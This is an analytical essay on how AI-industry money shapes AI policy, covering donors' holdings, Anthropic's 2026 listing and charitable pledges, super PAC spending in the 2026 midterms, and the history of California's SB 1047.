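Money is the most obvious way for a company or its investors to influence a longtermist group, and American disclosure rules produce fairly good records of it. Foundations disclose their grants, publicly traded companies disclose their main shareholders, and political committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some non-profits may legally keep their donors secret, which leaves gaps in the records. Even complete financial records can't show that money changed a group's position, because donors mostly pick groups that already agree with them. Showing that would take evidence that the group held a different position before it received the money.

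### Four donors and their AI shares

Dustin Moskovitz is the tradition's largest donor. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That total covers global health, animal welfare and the EA movement as well as AI safety, so AI groups received less, probably far less. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to a single global-health grantmaker, GiveWell, to $1 billion. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026 by Transformer, a newsletter that Coefficient mainly funds, implies a lifetime total nearer $4 billion. Coefficient also directs other donors' money, which may explain part of the difference.

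Coefficient was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so its interest cannot have started with shares in either. In 2017, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit they have not named, and a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they did so to avoid profiting personally. That removes the personal motive, but if the non-profit spends the proceeds on the same causes, the people who run those causes still benefit when the shares rise in value.

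Jaan Tallinn has in recent years given tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly to work on AI risk. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, while his Future Fund made grants for AI safety, pandemic preparedness and many other causes. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and the bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. No longtermist group has had a stake in those shares since, so they can't explain what any such group did about later bills.

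Elon Musk fits least well because he has been a donor, an owner and a rival of the other owners, sometimes all in one year. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research in 2015, and OpenAI says he gave it less than $45 million in its non-profit years. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book a close match for his own philosophy. He then founded xAI, an OpenAI competitor that now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

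Strict rules on frontier developers would have lowered the value of most of these holdings, and some of the donors asked for strict rules anyway. The best-known case is the 2023 letter asking for a pause, which both Tallinn and Musk signed. The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six-month pause would have covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while Anthropic and the new xAI, both behind, could have kept working until they caught up. Tallinn's long-standing support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is better evidence that his shareholdings don't determine his policy positions, because the halt that Yudkowsky wants would hurt Anthropic's investors as badly as OpenAI's.

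### The Horizon fellowships

Grants can also pay for people who work inside government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some fellows worked for committees that would handle AI legislation. Critics told him that the network distracted lawmakers with remote catastrophes and steered them towards licensing rules that would raise barriers to entry and suit leading developers with ties to Open Philanthropy.

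Open Philanthropy replied that it had helped to fund Horizon's launch but took no active part in placing the fellows. Outside organizations have also long paid for congressional fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has been sending scientists to Congress since 1973, and in December 2023 *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, which all had an obvious interest in AI legislation, were helping to pay for its new AI fellows.

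The reply addresses the suggestion that a billionaire was placing staff in Senate offices, but not the worry about selection. Open Philanthropy chose to fund people interested in the risks of emerging technology, and Horizon chose among the applicants, so Congress heard more from such people than it otherwise would have. That is influence in the ordinary sense. It is a company's influence only if the donor was acting for the company, and the fellowships show only that the donor had an opportunity to do so. The case would be stronger with evidence that an office changed a clause or dropped a bill after a fellow arrived.

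### Anthropic's listing and the pledges

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, fell to $88.91 on the second and stood at $87.64 on the third.

Much of this wealth is supposed to go to charity. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports, which gives the usual figure for the pledge:

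7 × 240 million × 0.8 × $83 ≈ $112 billion

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its staff take part in a donation programme, and the company contributes up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. The fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matches were worth roughly $136 billion at the offer price, and the founders' share brings the total close to $250 billion.

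Anthropic's filing for the listing described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so none of the founders has to give anything, and they have not settled amounts, dates or recipients. The founders cannot sell shares for up to a year after the listing, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Even a founder who honours the pledge in full would keep a personal interest in the company of 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion at $83 a share.

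These numbers make it possible to estimate what a law would cost the charities. The pledges cover about 3 billion shares, so each dollar on the share price is worth about $3 billion to them. If a law requiring safety tests and published plans cost Anthropic $100 million a year, and investors valued the company at 30 times its yearly profit, the law would take $3 billion, or 0.2%, off a $1.5 trillion valuation. That is 17 cents a share, or about half a billion dollars less for charity. The fall in the share price on the second day of trading, which involved no law, cost the charities nearly $25 billion.

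A halt to training could cost the charities far more than a reporting law would, because Anthropic's valuation depends on the growth investors expect from future models. If a halt cut that valuation by a third, the charities would lose more than $80 billion. A group hoping for this money therefore has a very large financial reason to keep quiet about a pause, but almost none to resist a reporting law.

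Critics make a similar argument about the groups that are supposed to check on Anthropic. Transformer reported in March that Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, had written in a post that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might review its safety claims. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In the same post, Karnofsky favoured measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. One commenter on a forum for effective altruists predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

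The argument is that Anthropic employees who think their company is doing the right thing will give to groups that run safety tests, do alignment research and suggest rules that companies can accept. Those groups will hire, while groups that want Anthropic to stop will stay the same size. On this argument, after some years, legislators looking for an expert will mostly find people who sincerely hold views Anthropic can accept. No one has to make a threat or change their mind for this to happen. Social ties make it easier. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

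Some of these groups have already turned down such money. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and told Transformer that it had declined other donations to protect its impartiality. Coefficient has publicly asked for more funders of AI safety, partly to correct its own blind spots. Much of the Anthropic money may also go to causes unrelated to AI, such as GiveWell's leading charities, which provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin supplements and vaccines. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, expects employees to mostly keep their pledges and would like them to spend money on improving their own industry. He adds that paying people to hold you accountable always carries a risk.

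METR's rule is a good answer for METR, but it doesn't cover other groups. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large labs. Three other non-profits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no published policy in March on gifts from the labs' employees. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI research to halt, which its possible donors don't want to hear, so one can infer little about a group's positions from a missing policy.

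The timing also supports the defence. Anthropic let employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Before that there was little Anthropic money for anyone to seek, though a farsighted group might have expected it. So the pledges explain little about the positions longtermist groups took in 2023 or 2024. They could affect later positions even before the founders sell or donate any shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected wealth. Coefficient gave a similar reason for its larger promise to GiveWell. Grantmakers are already planning around these shares, at least for global health. If this planning extends to AI policy, the budgets of groups that ask for binding limits should grow more slowly over the next few years than those of groups whose tests feed into the companies'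 own safety policies.

### Two networks of super PACs

Election spending shows what people in the industry will pay to prevent. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give to candidates. The first big super PAC for AI, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its strategy as punishing lawmakers who push state rules.

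Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, lists $50.3 million in receipts up to the end of 2025. Half came from Andreessen Horowitz, in equal shares from its two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that the writer Molly White built from FEC data. The tracker also lists $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway.

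Two years after Andreessen accused big AI companies of wanting a cartel, he and Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were the main donors to a committee that aimed to stop states from regulating AI. This fits poorly with the entry-barrier version, at least for OpenAI, but doesn't refute it, because established firms may well want one weak federal standard, as Yandle would expect. The money also came from the Brockmans personally, not from OpenAI, and many people at the company hated the donation. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

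In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the committee had received no new donations in the third quarter and that Conway, according to his spokesman, regretted giving. It was published in Transformer, which is tied to one side of this fight through its funder, but the filings support the claim about donations. Citation Needed counts $75.1 million in contributions to the lead committee for the whole election cycle, and the committee had received that much by February 2026.

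Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. It asks for stronger safeguards and supports candidates of both parties. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports from FEC filings that Public First Action passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections. If that condition covers the full $40 million, the election money came from other donors, whom the non-profit does not have to name. Even then, Anthropic's gift would have helped by paying for other work, which left more of those donors' money for elections.

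In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) classes two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as populists who care mainly about who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI employees and teachers' unions, while Tomorrow Together has leaders from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and the Democratic left. In *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, Curi (2026) reports that Guardrails targeted candidates of either party who had taken AI industry money. Little of this spending is longtermist by any sensible definition, though journalists count all of it as "safety" spending. One longtermist donor is Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that he began giving because he feared a rich and ruthless committee would frighten politicians into silence.

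*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the campaign finance reform group Campaign Legal Center, describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as parts of a single industry buying favourable policies. That is fair as an account of who controls the debate, but it obscures what each network wanted, since the two were mostly trying to get different laws.

### Why the totals disagree

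Almost every article on these elections gives a different total. The main ones measure different things:

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's own claim | $125 million | Raised in late 2025, with affiliated super PACs and non-profits |
| Citation Needed | $80.8 million | Raised by the same network's super PACs over the whole cycle |
| Citation Needed | $37.3 million | Spent by that network on 50 races |
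| Gage | $27.9 million | Spent by the industry side up to 6 November |
| Gage | $44.4 million | Spent by safety and populist super PACs up to 6 November |
| Curi | $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors up to mid-October |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Given by AI companies, executives and investors on both sides |

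The $125 million is the committee's own figure (NOTUS, 2026). Koltai attributes it to FEC filings, which show much less. Part of the gap is money in non-profits, which do not disclose their donors, and part is probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz arrived only in February, and Brockman's never did. The Campaign Legal Center's figure also counts gifts, including those to non-profits, so it is not comparable with what the super PACs spent.

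Curi's $48 million and Gage's $44.4 million measure different things. Curi's figure includes individual donors, among them researchers at OpenAI and at the safety organisation Redwood, while Gage's covers only super PACs and extends three weeks later.

The two totals for industry-side spending, $27.9 million and $37.3 million, are harder to reconcile. Gage takes the lower one, for November, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It must leave something out, because Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in Transformer three weeks earlier. The tracker also appears to undercount spending in the South Carolina Senate race. For Leading the Future's support of the Republican there, Gage gives $3.2 million from the tracker and $4.8 million from press reports, while Citation Needed gives $5.2 million. The higher total is probably closer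 to the truth.

That figure helps explain The Intercept's count. Stan (2026), citing *Wired*, reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. That leaves about $27 million for the primaries. Subtracting this from Sledge's $50.7 million gives about $23 million for Public First, close to the $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to its super PACs. White's tracker put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats just after the election, so the safety side's share was somewhere above $40 million on either tracker. Committees calling for regulation therefore outspent the industry's largest network, which few people would have predicted when that network started with a reported $100 million. A good deal of the committees' money came from the network that Anthropic backs.

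Even accurate spending totals don't show who received the money. Leading the Future has sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this hides the advertisers and consultants who do the work. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC doesn't have enough commissioners to rule on the complaint.

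### The race that Alex Bores lost

In June 2026 Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier models, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. According to Citation Needed, this was 22% of the network's spending on candidates and all of its spending against candidates. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. The difference may come from allied committees, since staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and a trading firm had their own committee.

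Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The donors had spent $8.2 million against Bores, and another supporter of regulation won. The spending makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as a way of gaining a vote in Congress. Sledge compares the AI committees to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built up a large fund and used it to punish candidates in 2024. The warning may have backfired, since Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

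The $8.2 million is a minimum estimate of what beating Bores was worth to the donors. It is evidence against the idea that every large developer secretly welcomes safety laws, since OpenAI's president was paying to defeat a man who had written one. It is less informative about the single-company version. Anthropic's allies spent heavily for Bores while OpenAI's president helped pay for the attack on him, which one would expect if the law hurt OpenAI more, but also if Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. Manhattan voters may not have heard this argument. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from this year's elections and found that advertisements paid for by the two networks often did not mention AI.

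### The November results

After New York, the industry's network became cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested races in the general election. Some of Leading the Future's spending is hard to connect with its stated aims, such as $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In reply to criticism, the group said that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

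The network spent more that autumn on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". It entered two other competitive races, in Montana and North Carolina, and lost both. Public First's Democrats won, including the California legislator Scott Wiener, while most of its Republicans lost. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked in the general election lost. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

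The results probably owe much less to the money than either camp suggests. Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. All but one of the candidates whom the two populist committees attacked were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Hashim (2026), who would have had reason to claim a victory for safety, concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre for its noise and power use without supporting safety tests.

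The effect of party is clearest in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

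## California's SB 1047: who supported it, who fought it and why

A fight over a single bill can show more about what an industry wants than its election spending does, because companies have to write down what they want changed. The best-documented fight of this kind was over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. A group with longtermist funding helped write the bill, most large American AI developers took a position on it, and the legislature published each version of the text.

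### Origin and contents

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, began with an outline bill, SB 294, in 2023, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that propose it or help to draft it, and SB 1047 had three. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on behalf of the group that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety several million dollars, which ties it to longtermism. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power.

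The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. According to the staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models in June 2024 had taken about 10^25 operations to train, so the bill covered no model then known.

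The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, similar losses from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision, and other equally grave harms. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

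Open-source developers feared that the shutdown requirement meant building a kill switch into every model. In the final text, the requirement covered only training and copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its model's weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's main provisions. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For the smallest model covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages, which had no such cap. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety plan with those of developers with comparable models.

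The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even dangers from models below the cost threshold. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if a later budget paid for it.

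### The recorded positions

The committee's June analysis lists 39 organisations in support, including the three sponsors, and 19 opposed. Roughly a third of the supporters work on AI safety, such as Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The Service Employees International Union's California council and the Latino Community Foundation also supported the bill. The opponents included the state Chamber of Commerce, the main technology trade associations, and the Flasher Barricade Association, which has no obvious stake in frontier models. No frontier developer appears on either list. The large companies explained their positions in letters later that summer, so the table combines the June list with those letters and press reports.

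| Who | Position | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | For | Sponsored the bill |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | For | Posted in August that California should probably pass it |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy | For, if amended | Registered in June |
| Anthropic | For, if amended; then guardedly favourable | Wrote letters in July and August |
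| OpenAI | Against | Asked for federal rules instead; registered lobbyists |
| Google | Critical | Wrote to Wiener with its concerns |
| Meta | Critical | Wrote to Wiener that the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Wrote to Wiener on 2 August; registered lobbyists |
| Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups | Against | Registered lobbyists |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and others | Against | Registered in June; the Chamber's coalition urged a "no" vote in August |
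| Democrats on the House Science Committee | Against | Wrote to the Assembly's speaker after the amendments |

The lobbyists' registrations come from Fortune (2024), and the positions of Google, Meta and OpenAI from a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Musk posted his support under his own name, but his company would have had to obey the law if it trained a large enough model. He was also suing OpenAI that summer, and OpenAI was further ahead, so his support is weak evidence of his motives.

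The opponents' objections varied. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". Andrew Ng, who had accused big technology companies the year before of inflating fears, told KQED that start-ups would end up hiring lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against hypothetical risks. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill would punish developers for what third parties did with their models, and noted that many coalition members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. AlgorithmWatch had complained that talk of extinction was producing voluntary codes in place of law. In this case, companies cited their voluntary commitments to argue against a law that a longtermist group had requested.

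The legislature's staff also responded to the talk of extinction differently than AlgorithmWatch would expect. In their June analysis, they quoted the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement, named the executives who signed the statement, and offered both documents as reasons for binding rules on those executives' companies.

### What changed between June and August

The legislature amended the bill ten times, five times in each house, according to the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Some of the changes made it stricter. Until June, a developer could exempt itself by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every covered developer would have to assess its models. It also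 required outside audits. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript on CalMatters.

Later changes mostly went the other way. The table compares the bill's text after the June hearing with the version the legislature passed.

| Subject | June | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division issues guidance, accredits auditors and charges fees | No Division; an existing agency writes a few regulations, and a nine-member board approves them |
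| Duty of the developer | "Reasonable assurance" of no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labour; no stated link to harm | Same percentages of computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Compliance statement | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no accreditation |
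| Fine-tuning | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if it also costs over $10 million |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers | May report violations to the attorney general | May also report to the Labor Commissioner, and about dangerous models of any size |

Of the changes to the bill, the removal of the Division and the early penalties follows Anthropic's July letter most closely. Anthropic offered its support if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, giving companies more freedom in how to prevent a catastrophe but holding them responsible if one occurred. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* attributes the August amendments to the company's suggestions, and Fortune reports that Wiener adopted several of those suggestions.

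Anthropic did not get every change it wanted, since the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred and the yearly audits stayed. In its August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) objected that the audits and the agency's regulations preserved some of the early enforcement it had wanted to remove. Its chief executive wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. The letter stopped short of an endorsement but was friendlier than anything the other large developers wrote.

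The loss of the pricing rule matters for the entry-barrier argument. Uniform prices would have protected start-ups that rent models or computing from a large company, so dropping the rule helped large developers and cloud companies. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning helped small firms. After both changes, the Chamber's coalition still said in late August that no amount of adjustment could fix the bill.

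### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Senate opposition grew even though the bill had become milder on balance, probably because most of the lobbying came after May. Congressional Democrats also opposed the bill. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but wrote that the bill's underlying construction still had substantial problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited two California Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, when it urged a veto.

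Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

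Newsom's argument about small models would justify a broader law, but his veto left the large ones unregulated too. The Chamber's coalition had made the same point five weeks earlier, complaining that a threshold based on size was both "overly broad and too narrow". His second objection, about where a model is used, applies better to other harms. Whether a hospital or a lender uses a model matters a great deal for privacy and discrimination, but hardly affects whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of its safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. His summary leaves out the bill's strongest provision, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

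The legislature did not override the veto. An override required a two-thirds vote in each house, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48.

The evidence does not establish that the veto was regulatory capture. The companies acted deliberately and got the outcome they wanted, but Carpenter and Moss would also ask for evidence that the companies' lobbying changed Newsom's mind, and for an account of the public interest that people outside the dispute could accept. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener pointed to polls showing overwhelming support for the bill, including among technology workers. These polls are weak evidence of what the public wanted, because answers about an unfamiliar bill depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. One can say with confidence only that the largest companies got their way without a longtermist group's help, and despite the opposition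 of one.

### Would the bill have kept start-ups out?

On Andreessen's account, large companies would be able to afford the rules and small ones wouldn't. The committee's staff disagreed that the requirements were onerous, because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and resembled procedures that large developers already claimed to follow. Opponents answered with a study by Encina Advisors (2024), which described a Californian industry with 3,496 establishments, 111,259 employees and $24 billion in wages. According to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), the study concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave. But the industry code behind those figures covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences generally, and almost none of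 those establishments would ever have trained a model on that scale. Any that did might not have escaped the bill by leaving California, because its definition of a developer does not depend on where the company is based.

As a rough estimate, a developer might employ 15 people on compliance at $400,000 each, pay $1 million for the audit and spend 1% of its training budget on extra tests. That would come to $8 million, or 8%, on a $100 million training run and $17 million, or 1.7%, on a $1 billion run. The smallest covered developer would therefore pay nearly five times as much per dollar of computing as a developer with a $1 billion run, giving larger developers the kind of advantage that Peltzman described for large drug companies.

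It would also be able to spend $100 million on computing for one model. Few firms in the world could do that in 2024, and none of them was a small start-up. Pay, data and failed experiments might well bring the full cost of such a model to $300 million, which would put compliance below 3% of the total. If compliance actually cost three times as much, or $24 million, it could deter a company hoping to join the leaders, so the conclusion depends on the estimate being roughly right. The cost of liability is harder to estimate, since court damages that would only hurt Google could ruin a firm of that size.

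A start-up that spent $20 million on training would have paid nothing under the bill, so the bill would not have raised small rivals' costs in Salop and Scheffman's sense. The threshold would also have become harder for small companies to reach over time. The agency could have changed the required number of operations, but not the $100 million spending threshold, which would have risen with inflation. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, $100 million buys about 2.9 times as many operations after three years (1 ÷ 0.7³), so a firm could train a much larger model without being covered. A developer just above the spending threshold might also have cut its spending to get below it.

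The Chamber of Progress, a trade association that Amazon and Google help to fund, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers because it treated models built on theirs more lightly than new ones. The bill did treat them differently, but a new model faced the full set of duties only above the threshold, so the difference mattered to very few companies.

Small firms had more reason to worry about open-weight models. A developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over modified versions of its model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, close to a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee this. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and a statement by OpenAI that a model's behaviour begins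 to change after 50 to 100 new examples. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the leaked figure. Somebody could therefore undo a model's safeguards with very little computing while the original developer remained responsible for the result.

A company that publishes its model weights cannot control how others fine-tune them, so Meta would have had more to lose from the bill than OpenAI or Anthropic, which kept theirs private. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models, start-ups that built on them would have had to rent from its competitors. This is the most plausible way the bill could have hurt small companies, and the August amendments only partly dealt with it. The threat was not immediate, because Meta's largest open-weight model that summer was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. OpenAI and Google criticised the bill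 even though they stood to gain from Meta's trouble.

### Could the companies have wanted it after all?

Critics can reply that public opposition is easy and may hide a private advantage. A company that expects a law to weaken its rivals might still complain about it, to win milder terms and to avoid appearing to have written its own rules. Wei and colleagues noted the opposite pattern, so this suspicion needs evidence. Nobody has produced a memo or a lobbyist's message in which OpenAI, Google or Meta asked legislators to pass the bill. OpenAI registered lobbyists on it, and it would make little sense for a company to pay people to defeat a law it wanted.

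OpenAI's stated reason leaves more room for doubt. It said it wanted the federal government to regulate AI, which is what Yandle would expect an established firm to want. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had proposed no change to the bill except leaving regulation to the federal government. He asked whether it would support an otherwise identical federal law, and whether people who had called the bill a gift to OpenAI would now take that back. His first question is a good test, but Congress had no prospect of passing such a law in August 2024, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no law. OpenAI might have welcomed a federal rule that burdened its competitors, which would support Andreessen's suspicion about the company but would not show that SB 1047 was such a rule.

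### What Anthropic gained

The amendments are better evidence for the critics. One company with close ties to effective altruism asked for specific changes, legislators made several of them, and the company then became more favorable to the bill. Consumer groups thought the changes weakened the bill, but its longtermist sponsor kept supporting it, as a group captured by the industry would also have done.

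Removing the Division and limiting penalties helped every covered developer about equally, so these changes did little to put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI or Google. They fit the argument that the industry got weak rules better than the argument that one company gained an advantage over its rivals. The provision most likely to favour Anthropic in particular let courts compare a developer's safety plan with its competitors' plans. Anthropic had published a detailed safety policy in 2023, and in August it praised the way the amended bill would weigh such plans in deciding liability. However, the June text, written before the company's letter, already included a similar comparison in its model jury instructions. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from the idea, but it did not introduce it.

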